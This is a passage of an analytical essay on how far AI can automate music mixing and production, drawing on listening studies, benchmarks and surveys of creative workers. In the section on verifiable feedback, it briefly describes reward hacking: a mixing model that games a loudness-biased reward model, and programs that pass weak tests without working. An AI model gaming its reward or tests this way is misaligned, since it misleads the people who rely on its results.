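New styles are a different problem, because the scores come from people who are used to existing music. Raters in 1950 would probably have marked down a deliberately distorted guitar, and a model trained on their scores would have removed the distortion. Later raters might well have liked it, but only after some musicians had ignored the earlier raters' taste. A producer who can predict which odd ideas people will like in two years therefore has a skill that a model of average current taste lacks, though it is unclear how many producers can do this.

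The singer with the demo may want her voice to sound as if she were alone in her kitchen, and software could learn little about that from thousands of other people's preferences. But she can tell the software what she wants, or it can learn from her choices. Twenty choices between two versions could in principle distinguish about a million different tastes (2^20). Real choices are less informative, because people are inconsistent and many of the comparisons overlap, but the singer might find twenty quick comparisons easier than explaining what she means by "closer".

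### Why code and mathematics came first

A more cautious version of the argument, that subjective work should be harder to automate, has much better support. AI learns faster when a computer can check the answers. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), explains this by how much a model can practise. To practise, it must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for the good ones.

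Code and mathematics fit this description well. A computer can run 300,000 tests of short programs in an afternoon. A person needs six minutes to compare two versions of a three-minute song, so 300,000 comparisons would take 30,000 hours. A company with millions of users can collect many of these comparisons for free by recording which version users keep, but this still gives far less feedback per attempt than a programmer's tests.

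The feedback is also less reliable. When people briefly compare two versions of a recording, they tend to prefer the louder one. A reward model trained on such comparisons may score louder mixes higher even when they aren't better, and the mixing model will then learn to raise its score by making everything loud. A program can similarly pass badly written tests without doing its job, but a developer can fix tests more easily than listeners' biases.

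Some kinds of taste are even harder to automate because the verdict takes years. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument about research taste, the ability to choose promising scientific questions. Even expert reviewers often can't tell how important an idea will be, so, on this argument, training on human preferences or other AI models' verdicts won't be enough. Most music work is judged much sooner. A client knows within minutes whether she likes a mix, and a streaming service can see within days how many people skip the song. Only the most original production work, the kind that starts a new style, is similarly slow to judge.

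Mixing also includes work that a computer can check by measuring whether a recording distorts, whether a click remains, or whether two microphones partly cancel each other out. By this reasoning, software should take over the corrective part of the job before the expressive part. The engineers who answered Vanka and colleagues would prefer roughly that order.

The order in which AI learns tasks doesn't show where it will stop, though. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. In METR's original plot, this length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the plot in November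 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new test for AI models, and METR's staff judged the results. Newsroom America reported that the models' work had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, while newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

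Designing a test has little in common with mixing a song except that someone has to judge the result, but METR's findings still count against the idea that AI improves only where a computer can check its work. Subjectivity may therefore only delay the automation of an engineer's work. Nobody knows for how long, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that a person has to judge to remain hard to establish.

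### Feeling and context

Some of the engineers in Vanka and colleagues' study argued that software doesn't understand the feelings that go into a mix. Even if that's true and software feels nothing, it could still make moving music unless the maker has to feel what the listener feels. Human musicians don't seem to need to do this. A film composer can write convincing music for a funeral scene while she is cheerful, because she knows which sounds make people sad. A model trained on millions of recordings may pick up much of the same knowledge, including from musicians who really were sad. Listening to its music would test whether it has picked up enough.

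Software's lack of intent is less of an obstacle in mixing than in producing. An artist usually knows what she wants from a mix and hires an engineer to carry it out, which software could do without any aims of its own. But many artists hire a producer because they don't yet know what the record should be. A music generator can quickly offer many directions, but someone still has to decide which one they want. That could be the producer or the artist, who would then no longer need to pay a producer.

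The more practical complaint was that AI tools lacked context. Vanka and colleagues found that engineers distrusted tools that analyse a single track without considering the rest of the mix. One forum user wrote that AI tools wouldn't work at a professional level because clients asking for revisions are "very precise in what they want on a granular level". This was a fair description of most of the tools in 2023, but it is a complaint about missing information. An engineer gets that information from the demo, from songs the client admires and from conversation, and most of it can also be given to a computer. Vanka and colleagues proposed tools that accept written descriptions and audio examples. Suno's v6 model already takes both, though it uses them to make songs rather than to mix a client's tracks.

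The remaining difficulty is that clients don't give some information unless somebody draws it out of them. A singer may say the drums are too loud when she is actually bothered by how nervous she sounds, and an engineer who has worked with her before may notice. Software could learn to ask better questions and remember old sessions, so this doesn't prove that it must fail. But the singer would have to spend time answering, and some clients pay an engineer so that they don't have to think about such details.

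### A human maker

Of the four claims, only the claim that the value lies in a human having made the work would logically still hold if AI could match every sound an engineer makes. If a buyer wants a song because a particular person wrote it, an identical song from a machine won't satisfy her, just as a perfect copy of a signature isn't an autograph. The claims about feeling and context may be true, but they could stop being true with the next model.

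Antoniou's paper distinguishes two reasons people may avoid algorithms. They may believe the results will be worse, or they may dislike choosing an algorithm even when the results are equally good. A free trial can change the belief but not the dislike, so only the dislike would protect an engineer from being replaced by software that is as good as she is.

We can't deduce how common that dislike is or what people will pay to act on it. The dislike also protects an engineer only if the client knows how the mix was made. A singer who insists on a human engineer could unknowingly pay $500 for an automatic mix with a few adjustments. Unless she can hear the difference, her preference won't stop other engineers from losing the job to the one who made the mix in ten minutes.

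## Blind tests of AI work against human work

A blind test could show whether the singer can hear the difference between an automatic mix and an engineer's. In some blind tests, people guess which item a machine made, and in others they choose the one they prefer. The results can differ, because a listener may recognize the AI song and still like it better. Other experiments, which aren't blind, measure how people's opinions change when they learn, or believe, that AI made the work.

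### Can people tell?

In the best-known test, the music streaming service Deezer (2025) had the market research company Ipsos play three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries. Participants had to say whether each track was fully AI-generated, and 97% failed.

To pass, a participant had to judge all three tracks correctly. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that people who got two out of three right still counted as unable to tell the difference. Only 3% of participants passed, much lower than the 12.5% (one in eight) expected from tossing a coin for each track.

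The headline figure may reflect what people expected to hear as much as what they heard, so it doesn't necessarily mean the AI songs sounded more human than the real one. People who heard no difference, but assumed that most music is made by humans, might answer "AI" only one time in five. Since two of the three tracks were AI-generated, they would identify all three correctly 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 3%, of the time.

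The choice of songs matters too, because the 9,000 listeners heard only three. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock tracks, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. When O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, only one got all three right, and 43% of the group's answers were correct. Several found one song so obviously artificial that they suspected a trap and answered that it was real.

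Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues ran a more informative test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 and paired them with songs by independent artists from the music site Jamendo. Each participant heard two random pairs and two pairs that a computer had rated as very similar. The researchers excluded people who failed a check involving Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or already knew one of the songs, which left 308 participants in the analysis.

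When listeners picked one song in a random pair as the AI one, they were right 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs also had lyrics. Similar songs are probably easier to compare because differences of style don't distract the listener. These percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which listeners said that AI had made both songs or neither, or that they couldn't tell. If those answers are counted as wrong, about a third of all answers were correct.

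People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music services. Many cited the vocals or the lyrics to explain their choices. A producer would therefore probably recognize more AI songs than a typical customer, which may be one reason professionals and the public disagree about how good these songs are.

Results also depend heavily on the generator. In *SONICS* (2024), people listening to 25-second clips recognized 82% of the songs from Suno v3.5 as AI-generated, but only 23% of those from one of Udio's models. James O'Donnell of MIT Technology Review quizzed his newsroom on songs in 12 genres, and the average score was 46%, according to Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025). So people can sometimes recognize AI music, especially when they compare similar songs and know what to listen for, but a casual listener who hears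 one song on a playlist probably can't do so reliably.

### Which songs and texts do people prefer?

An artist deciding whether to hire someone wants to know whether AI or a person would produce the better result. Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, asked more than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 to choose between 10-second instrumental clips from 12 AI models and from human recordings on Jamendo. The three highest-ranked models, Suno v3.5, Suno v3 and Udio, all ranked above the human recordings.

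*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a tenth of these comparisons. The two Suno models won 67–69% of their comparisons and the human recordings won 59%. These figures include wins against all opponents, some of them very poor generators, so they don't show how often people preferred Suno to a human. Kim and colleagues describe the human recordings as mostly amateur.

The result therefore suggests that by 2024 a generator could beat a hobbyist's instrumental over ten seconds, which is bad news for anyone selling cheap background music. It doesn't show that the generator could beat a record that a label had spent $10,000 on. Figueiredo and colleagues took their human songs from the same Jamendo collection, so their test has the same limitation.

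However, these tests used old models, and developers now mostly test generators against one another. In the *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026), 50 raters with experience of creating or producing music compared AI songs blind. They preferred Qwen-Music to Suno v5 in 55% of comparisons but were almost evenly split between Qwen-Music and Suno v5.5. In *YuE2* (2026), experts compared the YuE2 generator's best-of-eight songs with songs from several versions of Suno. They preferred YuE2 to Suno v4.5, were almost evenly split between YuE2 and v5, and preferred v6 to YuE2. Neither comparison included human songs, but the results suggest that Suno has kept improving since it beat the amateurs.

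*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested AI writing against much stronger human competition. AI models and writers from graduate creative writing programmes imitated 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. 28 expert and 131 ordinary readers then compared the excerpts without knowing which ones AI had written.

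When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the humans. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI's text, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The extra training and generating the text cost a median total of $81 per author.

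The reversal is a reason not to conclude much from a test that AI loses. The experts' objections to the first batch were valid, but they concerned flaws such as cliché, which further training removed. However, the task suited AI. A model imitating a known author for a page has many examples to learn from, whereas a novelist has to find something worth saying and sustain it for 300 pages.

### Automatic mixing against engineers

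Tests of automatic mixing are much smaller. In *Automatic Music Mixing using a Generative Model of Effect Embeddings*, Moliner, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues (2025) tested MEGAMI, a system they had trained on about 20,000 professionally mixed songs. Like the generative models described earlier, it chooses among plausible mixes instead of averaging them. Twelve volunteers, half of them with production experience, rated mixes of seven songs in different genres while sitting in isolated booths. For each song, they heard a human engineer's mix, MEGAMI's mix and three other automatic mixes.

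MEGAMI came close to the human mixes overall. Listeners rated it clearly higher on some songs, including the grunge and Britpop ones, and lower on others. With twelve listeners and seven songs, the uncertainty is large, and a different seven songs could easily have changed the result. One of the other automatic mixes only set every track to the same perceived loudness, yet it did surprisingly well on some songs, such as the disco one, so scoring well on a short excerpt doesn't always take much skill.

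Songs with many tracks seem harder for AI to mix. *Understanding Automatic Mixing* (Shi, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested MEGAMI on 15-second excerpts of three pop and rock songs with 23 to 27 tracks each, although the public version was trained on examples with at most 14. Listeners gave its mixes an average of 55 out of 100. The score rose to 62 when software first balanced groups of related tracks, such as the low drums, and MEGAMI then combined the groups. People still had to sort the tracks into groups by hand, one of the tasks engineers would most like to be rid of.

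Of the 26 participants in the same test, 19 finished, and 18 gave consistent enough ratings when they unknowingly heard the same mix twice. Most of those 18 had experience in mixing or production. If many music fans can't rate a mix consistently, they are unlikely to notice that an artist has switched from a good engineer to decent software. The artist, who pays for the mix, might still notice.

*Agentic Music Post-Production* (Koo, Koo and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for MixAgent, a system that works more like an engineer. The user gives it the separate tracks and a finished song whose sound the mix should resemble. MixAgent sorts the tracks into groups, chooses effects such as compression and echo for each group, and sets their controls. One trained model then identifies what needs correcting, and another proposes new settings. The user can inspect and change every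 setting afterwards.

Eleven listeners rated the production quality of ten excerpts on a scale from 0 to 100. They preferred MixAgent's mixes to those of three general AI models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but rated the original human mixes substantially higher than MixAgent's. MixAgent may have fallen short partly because it learned from only 165 short excerpts and had a small set of effects to choose from. Koo and colleagues didn't include MEGAMI in this listening test, so we can't tell from the two studies which system is better.

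The general models did badly because their mixes often got worse when the researchers asked them to listen to their own work and improve it. After three rounds of self-criticism, GPT-4o-audio's mixes were less like the professional ones than its first attempts. An engineer's second version is usually better than the first, so a model that can't improve its own work can't do a large part of the job.

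AI seems to be better at giving written advice about mixing. *MixAssist* (Clemens and Marasović, 2025) compared a model's advice with what human experts had said at the same point in a conversation. Evaluators preferred the model's answer 40% of the time and the expert's 33%, and otherwise found both good or both bad. The experts' answers often won when they gave a specific instruction straight away, such as turning a sound down, while the model offered general analysis.

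### What a label changes

In the experiments so far, participants did not know who had made the work. If people value human work for its own sake, their opinion of a piece should drop when they learn that a machine made it, even though it sounds the same.

*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) asked 178 people to rate how much they liked instrumental clips, from 1 to 5. Each person rated 18 of 76 clips, all AI-generated. The researchers told one group that AI had composed the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. They told a third group that some of the music was human and some AI, and asked them to guess which was which.

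The clips averaged 2.88 when people believed they were AI-generated and 3.18 when they believed they were soundtracks. The guessing group rated them 2.87, so the possibility of AI may put people off as much as certainty does. But no group heard the clips without being told anything about their origin. People may expect film music to be good, so the "soundtrack" label could have raised the ratings rather than the "AI" label lowering them.

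The effect is also uncertain. After Stammer and colleagues allowed for differences in personality, taste and attitudes to AI, the gap between the two labels shrank to 0.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.43, which includes zero. The choice of generator mattered much more, with clips from Suno v3.5 scoring 0.59 points higher than clips from Stable Audio. A listener who marks AI music down a little for being AI may still prefer a good AI track to a mediocre human one.

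Other studies have conflicting results. In the research that Stammer and colleagues review, Shank and colleagues (2023) found that people liked classical excerpts less when they believed AI had composed them, but found no such effect for electronic music. Ansani and colleagues (2024) found that people rated identical piano performances higher when they believed the pianist was human. Pasquier and colleagues (2016) found no significant bias against computer-composed string quartets. The bias against AI music seems to be larger where listeners expect to hear a person playing, which would protect a folk singer better than a dance music producer.

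Pasquier told DW that fans also like a musician's looks, attitude and personality (*AI music creates unease as it tops the charts*, 2025). Listeners rating anonymous clips can't consider these, so blind tests probably underestimate the value of a known human artist.

### Stated dislike and actual choices

Surveys find more hostility to AI music than the label experiments do. Deezer and Ipsos repeated their survey in 2026, again with 9,000 people in eight countries. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports the results under a headline about growing scepticism, but the changes from the figures Deezer published a year earlier are more mixed.

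| Answer | Who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would skip a fully AI-generated song | Streaming users, eight countries | 40% | 43% |
| Would like to filter such songs out | Streaming users, eight countries | 45% | 41% |
| Would listen at least once out of curiosity | Streaming users, eight countries | 66% | 61% |
| Believe they have heard such music | Adults in Germany | 36% | 50% |
| Expect such music to become popular | Adults in Germany | 46% | 33% |

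Curiosity about AI music has fallen and slightly more people say they would skip it, but fewer want to filter it out. The large drop is in Germans' expectation that AI music will become popular, which is a prediction about other people. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* describes a clearer decline in a survey by the data company Luminate. Net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025, where a negative number means more people are uncomfortable than comfortable with it. About a third of respondents were indifferent.

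People who say they would skip AI songs may not do so. In 2026, 43% of streaming users said they would skip AI songs and 61% said they would try one out of curiosity, so at least 4% must have said both. Listeners can also skip an AI song only if the service labels it or they recognise it, and the listening tests suggest that they often won't recognise it. What people play and what they pay are better evidence than what they tell pollsters. In the art print experiment that Imas cites, participants had to bid for the prints, but Stammer and colleagues asked only how much people liked the music.

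In the new survey, 57% of respondents in Germany would find it unacceptable for their favourite acts to use a voice that isn't their own, and 54% reject a complete song made with little human involvement. But 43% find AI acceptable in production work such as mixing or mastering, according to Schwarzkopp. This suggests that listeners' dislike of AI protects singers more than audio engineers.

### Whole commissioned projects

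Clients usually pay for a finished project, not just a good excerpt. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete 240 such projects, mostly collected from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including architecture, animation, graphic design and audio. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, so many were comparable in size to mixing a song.

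The AI gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. They know which version is the freelancer's, so the test isn't blind, and some may judge the AI more harshly. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring the projects against detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They switched to overall judgments, and evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, which suggests that people can agree on what counts as acceptable work even when taste is involved.

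When the index launched in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best score had reached 16.1% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes this score to Anthropic's Fable 5, and lists 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best system still failed on about five in six projects, but the top success rate had risen more than sixfold in nine months.

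The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists audio among its project types, but the projects are so varied that the overall score is a poor guide to how well AI does audio work. A system that fails at architectural drawings might do well at cleaning up a podcast. At launch, the few projects on which AI matched the freelancers included some audio work, such as making sound effects for a video game and separating a voice from its accompaniment. These short, well-defined jobs are not much like producing a record, and specialised software was already good at separating voices.

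The index also leaves out some of the work that clients find hardest to delegate. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people. They got the briefs from the freelancers who had done the work and checked that these contained enough information to finish the job, though a real client often starts with much less.

### From a short clip to a month of revisions

The mixing tests leave out even more. A 15-second excerpt contains perhaps one verse line or half a chorus, while an engineer has to make a whole song work. She might raise the vocal slightly in the last chorus, or hold back the drums until the second verse so that their entry has more effect. MEGAMI can't do this because it chooses one set of effects per track for the entire song. Moliner and colleagues list changes over time and a consistent sound across an album as future work. Listeners who hear only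 a few seconds can't mark the system down for lacking either.

Then the client asks for changes. One of the experiments with MixAgent shows how hard it can be to act on them. Koo and colleagues gave the software advice in ordinary language, written by an AI model that knew the right settings. A typical comment might be that the vocal sounded squashed and needed to breathe. The software then had to work out which controls to move and by how much. Only 54% of its changes brought the mix closer to the professional one, even though the advice was correct. MixAgent's own trained critic, which didn't know the right settings but proposed numbers instead of words, improved the mix with 67% of its changes. (Moving closer to one professional mix isn't the same as pleasing a client, who might have liked a different mix.)

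Notes like "the vocal should feel closer" are much vaguer than that advice. But software lets a client try again immediately, an advantage that blind tests miss. Suppose the singer wants ten changes, and each attempt succeeds 90% of the time with an engineer and 60% of the time with software. If she repeats each request until it works, she will need about 11 attempts with the engineer and 17 with the software. The engineer may take a day over each attempt and the software a minute, so the software could finish the song weeks earlier despite being less reliable.

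This assumes that she can hear which attempts have failed, that a failed attempt doesn't spoil something else, and that she knows what to ask for. A hobbyist who can't say what is wrong with her mix may go through 50 versions and like none of them. An experienced artist who knows what sound she wants may find the software good enough, although she is also more likely to hear its mistakes.

In a fairer test, artists would finish their own unreleased songs, half with an engineer and half with software, and could ask for as many revisions as they liked. Researchers could record how long each song took, which version the artist released, and how much the artist would pay to work the same way again.

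## Surveys of fear, use and lost work

Surveys are useful because mixing engineers who are losing clients should notice it long before it shows up in employment statistics. Several organisations have surveyed music workers about AI, and the share who seem to fear for their work ranges from about a fifth to about four-fifths. Much of that spread comes from how the questions were worded and who answered them.

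### Fear among music workers

In May 2023, Bedroom Producers Blog asked 1,533 of its readers whether AI music generators could ever replicate "the unique touch of a human producer". Only 16.3% thought they could do so fully, while another 56.8% thought they could to some extent but not fully. The blog added the two groups together and reported that 73.1% thought generators could replace human producers, at least to some extent. The 73.1% therefore includes anyone who expects AI to manage only a passable imitation of a producer. MusicRadar's *No one noticed that half the playlist was AI-created* (2025) left out "to some extent" and reported that almost three quarters of producers felt generators "could replace them in the future".

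Three other surveys differed in their questions and respondents. Sound On Sound ran one for Sonarworks, which reports 1,194 respondents, 43% of them producers and 21% audio engineers. According to Inglis, over 70% were professionals with more than ten years' experience. Harteam Moore (2026) reports in *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* that more than 2,630 members of PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters, composers and publishers, answered its survey. The website Pro Tools Expert received 733 answers from audio professionals, in 2024 or earlier.

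| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom Producers Blog, 2023 | Can AI generators ever replicate a human producer's touch? | 16% fully, 57% to some extent |
| Bedroom Producers Blog, 2023 | Biggest concern about AI | 30% less originality, 19% producers losing work, 22% no worries |
| Sonarworks, 2026 | Concerns about AI | 77% loss of originality, 42% job displacement |
| Sonarworks, 2026 | Most likely future | 58% AI as a tool, 21% major automation with human oversight, 9% full automation |
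| PRS for Music, 2026 | Worry about competition from AI-generated music | 79% worried |
| Pro Tools Expert, 2024 or earlier | Concern about AI replacing jobs, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme) | Most common answer 2 in music, 3 in sound for film and television |

The table's figures for fear of losing work, 19% in 2023 and 42% in 2026, are not directly comparable. The blog's readers named only their biggest concern, while Sonarworks' respondents could evidently choose several, because the shares for the five main concerns add up to 263%. A producer who worried mostly about originality and a little about losing work would count towards the 42% but not the 19%. In both surveys, about six people chose job loss for every ten who chose originality, so producers' priorities may hardly have changed.

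The 9% who expect full automation chose the most extreme option in the survey, in which human producers become largely redundant. But "major automation with human oversight" could also eliminate most jobs, if one person can check the work of ten engineers. Even the 58% who expect AI to remain a tool could lose income to it, like the mixing engineer in the earlier example whose songs took six hours instead of ten. So the 9% is a poor measure of how many people expect to lose work to AI. It helps explain the optimistic title of Hypebot's article about the same survey, *The Future of Music Production Is Human*.

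PRS members have a different reason to worry, because they earn royalties when people play their songs and can lose income when an AI song takes their place on a playlist. An engineer on a flat fee doesn't lose money when listeners switch to AI songs until artists have less to spend on mixing.

PRS had also surveyed its members in August 2023. By the later survey, the share worried about competition had risen by only five percentage points, although the generators had improved greatly. The share who said they better understood how AI makes music had risen by 19 points, to over 70%. Learning more about the technology doesn't seem to have reassured many of them.

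Pro Tools Expert's readers were the calmest, but the survey may have encouraged this. Production Expert's invitation, *Do We Think AI Is Going To Affect Our Pro Audio Job?*, suggested as "good news" that AI "lets more people do more kinds of work". Readers then ranked five statements by how likely they were to be true. Three described benefits (higher productivity, higher earnings and a better work-life balance), and the other two were that AI would replace significant parts of the reader's role and that it would have no significant effect. A ranking can't show how likely readers thought each statement was. Someone who saw a 40% chance of replacement and a 50% chance of each of the other outcomes would have ranked replacement last.

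The site's editors were surprised that fewer than a third as many people answered this survey as their previous one, on sample rates, and wondered whether audio professionals weren't very interested in AI. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but the tools have changed so much that the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

Managers in the entertainment industry were more pessimistic. In a study that the Los Angeles Times reported in early 2024, more than 40% of participants expected AI to displace sound engineers within three years, and more than half expected it to displace sound designers, according to a Production Expert podcast. "Displace" could mean replacing a few engineers or nearly all of them. Still, managers decide whom to hire, so their expectations may predict future jobs better than the engineers' own.

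The largest survey of music workers comes from GEMA and SACEM, the German and French counterparts of PRS. In late 2023, 14,795 of their members answered, and 71% were afraid that AI could stop music creators from earning a living with their music. Complete Music Update (2024) describes the respondents as songwriters and publishers, so any report that 71% of audio engineers fear losing their living is probably applying this figure to the wrong profession. The question was also about music creators in general, so a successful film composer could have agreed because she was worried about beginners.

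In Australia and New Zealand, 82% of musicians agreed with an almost identical statement, according to sixpeas in *Why are 65-71% of musicians afraid of AI?* That statement used "concerned" rather than "afraid". People can be concerned about something without being afraid of it, so the wording could account for some of the difference.

### How many people use AI

Estimates of how many music workers use AI vary just as much, and a single survey can support several. In Sonarworks' survey, about 21% of respondents called themselves regular users and almost 49% were still experimenting, according to Owsinski's *Now We Know How Much Musicians Are Using AI Music Tech*, so about 70% had used AI at all. But 58% used AI for audio restoration, such as removing noise, so many of them apparently don't count occasional cleanup as regular AI use. Fewer respondents used mixing assistants (38%), mastering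 services (34%) or composition tools (21%).

AI use also varies by age and genre. In the GEMA and SACEM survey, 35% of respondents had used AI in making music, compared with 51% of those under 35 and 54% of those who made electronic music, according to Complete Music Update. A survey that reaches more young electronic producers will therefore find more AI use, even if nobody's habits have changed.

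The highest figure, that 87% of musicians use AI, comes from LANDR's *The State of AI in Music*, though some accounts wrongly attribute it to the Sonarworks survey. LANDR sells automatic mastering and other AI tools, and the 87% describes its own users, who are probably more likely than other musicians to use AI. The report also covers work outside the studio. Karine Vincent, a vice president at LANDR, describes artists using chatbots to help them build an audience. A singer who writes her own songs, hires a human engineer and asks ChatGPT for a press release may therefore count as an AI user.

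Among people who make images, reported AI use depends heavily on who is surveyed. Envato, which sells stock media and AI tools, surveyed 1,033 creatives, and 58% said they used AI every day (May, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, 2026). In Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), 85% of 378 professional visual artists said they never used generative AI in their work. Envato probably reached many of its own customers, while Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through artists' social networks, and 99% of their respondents disliked the technology.

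Using AI frequently doesn't guarantee a financial benefit. Only one in four of Envato's respondents reported one. The rest may be passing their savings on to clients because of competition, as in the mixing example, or they may mostly use AI for chores that nobody paid for.

More than half of Envato's respondents didn't tell clients that they used AI. In the Sonarworks survey, only 6% said they would deliberately conceal it. The two results are fairly compatible, because many of Sonarworks' respondents favoured "situational disclosure", which means admitting to AI use when someone asks. Clients who don't ask may still believe they are paying for ten hours of human work.

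### Who worries most

Music surveys rarely show which workers worry most. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) covers many occupations. Anthropic asked users of its AI model, Claude, to describe their hopes and fears for AI in their own words, then used Claude to infer each person's occupation, career stage and worries from the answers.

About a fifth of respondents voiced concern about AI displacing workers, far below the 79% of PRS members who worried about competition. But PRS asked its members about competition, while Claude's users had to bring up displacement themselves. People who fear for their jobs but are more excited about a new hobby might not have mentioned the fear.

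Worry increased with exposure, which Anthropic measures as the share of an occupation's tasks that people are using Claude for. With each additional 10 percentage points of exposure, the share of people who saw a threat to their own role rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned such a threat three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Audio engineers probably have low exposure by this measure, because people use Claude mainly for text and code, but software that works with sound could still threaten their jobs.

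People early in their careers were much more likely to worry than senior workers. Among respondents who said who gained from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior professionals. These results fit the concern that AI could make it harder for beginners to get started, although Anthropic could infer a career stage for only about half of respondents.

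Among people whose work AI had sped up, those with the largest speedups worried most, presumably because they could see how little time their work now took. But people whom AI had slowed down also worried a lot. They included artists and writers who found AI too rigid to help with their own work but still expected it to make work harder to find.

That combination makes sense if clients, rather than workers, decide which tool is good enough. An illustrator who wants a particular expression on a particular face may find an image generator useless, but a client who needs any friendly-looking dog for a newsletter won't have that problem. So a worker's complaint that AI doesn't help her is weak evidence that she can't lose clients to it.

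Everyone in the study had a personal Claude account and chose to answer, so artists who refuse to use AI are largely missing. Anthropic also warns that Claude may have misjudged people's occupations and other details.

### From fear to lost income

Workers usually fear greater losses than they report having suffered. Queen Mary University of London's *Key Findings* reports that respondents to a survey of British creative workers were more pessimistic about AI's future effects than about those they had already experienced.

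The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creative workers, about 70% of whom drew for a living, mostly as illustrators or manga artists. Almost 89% considered generative AI a serious threat to their livelihood and 93% were worried about losing work, but only about 12% said it had already reduced their earnings, according to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* divides the 12% into 9.3% who lost between 10% and 50% of their income and 2.7% who lost more than half, so the 12% seems to exclude people who lost less than 10%.

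The other respondents may still be right to worry, since they could lose work later. A smaller survey by the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association in spring 2026 found that 22% of about 300 visual creators had lost income to AI in the past year, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*. The most common reason was fewer orders from companies. With 300 respondents, chance could move the result by about five points either way, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference from the larger survey's 12%. But the two surveys reached different people, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that losses almost doubled.

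British novelists report more damage. In a study that the Institute for the Future of Work published with a Cambridge University centre, 39% said generative AI had hurt their income, and 51% expected it to replace them entirely. Only 9% of Sonarworks' respondents expected full automation. Novelists may well be more exposed, but the gap may also be partly because Sonarworks let its respondents choose less severe outcomes.

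British photographers report some of the heaviest losses. The Association of Photographers (AOP) surveyed its roughly 3,000 members in January 2026. About 600 answered, and 58% of those had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*. In September 2024 the share had been 30%, and by February 2025 it was already 58%, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. (1854 Photography's *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* gives a smaller rise, of "21 per cent", between the same two surveys.)

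The amounts of money are less reliable. The average loss to AI that photographers reported rose by 142%, from £14,400 to £34,900 a year, according to PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI*. The Association of Photographers' press release *Brave New World?* (2026) instead states that members' income was "down by 142%", which would make it negative. Respondents' total income rose by 10%. Losses and income could both have risen if photographers replaced the lost work with other jobs, or if those who answered in 2026 were more successful than those who answered in 2025.

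PhotoWorkout also estimates a loss of £104.7 million for the whole membership, which is £34,900 multiplied by 3,000. This assumes that members who didn't answer the survey lost as much as those who did, but the AOP's members also include students, agents and businesses. If only the roughly 350 respondents who reported lost work lost anything, and they lost £34,900 on average, the total is about £12 million. The real figure is probably between the two, but the survey data aren't enough to narrow it down much.

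The figures for commissioned images that members licensed have a similar problem. The total fell by 65%, from 1.8 million to 628,000, but the average per person fell by only 54%, from 10,500 to 4,800. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 171 photographers in 2025 and 131 in 2026, so part of the 65% drop seems to come from fewer people answering the question. A 54% fall would still be large if the two groups were comparable.

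### Illustrators and other visual artists

The Association of Illustrators (AOI) published a more detailed survey of 549 British illustrators in autumn 2026. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (新京报, The Beijing News, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. About 46% of respondents had at some point lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past 12 months, and for 22% that income had fallen by more than half.

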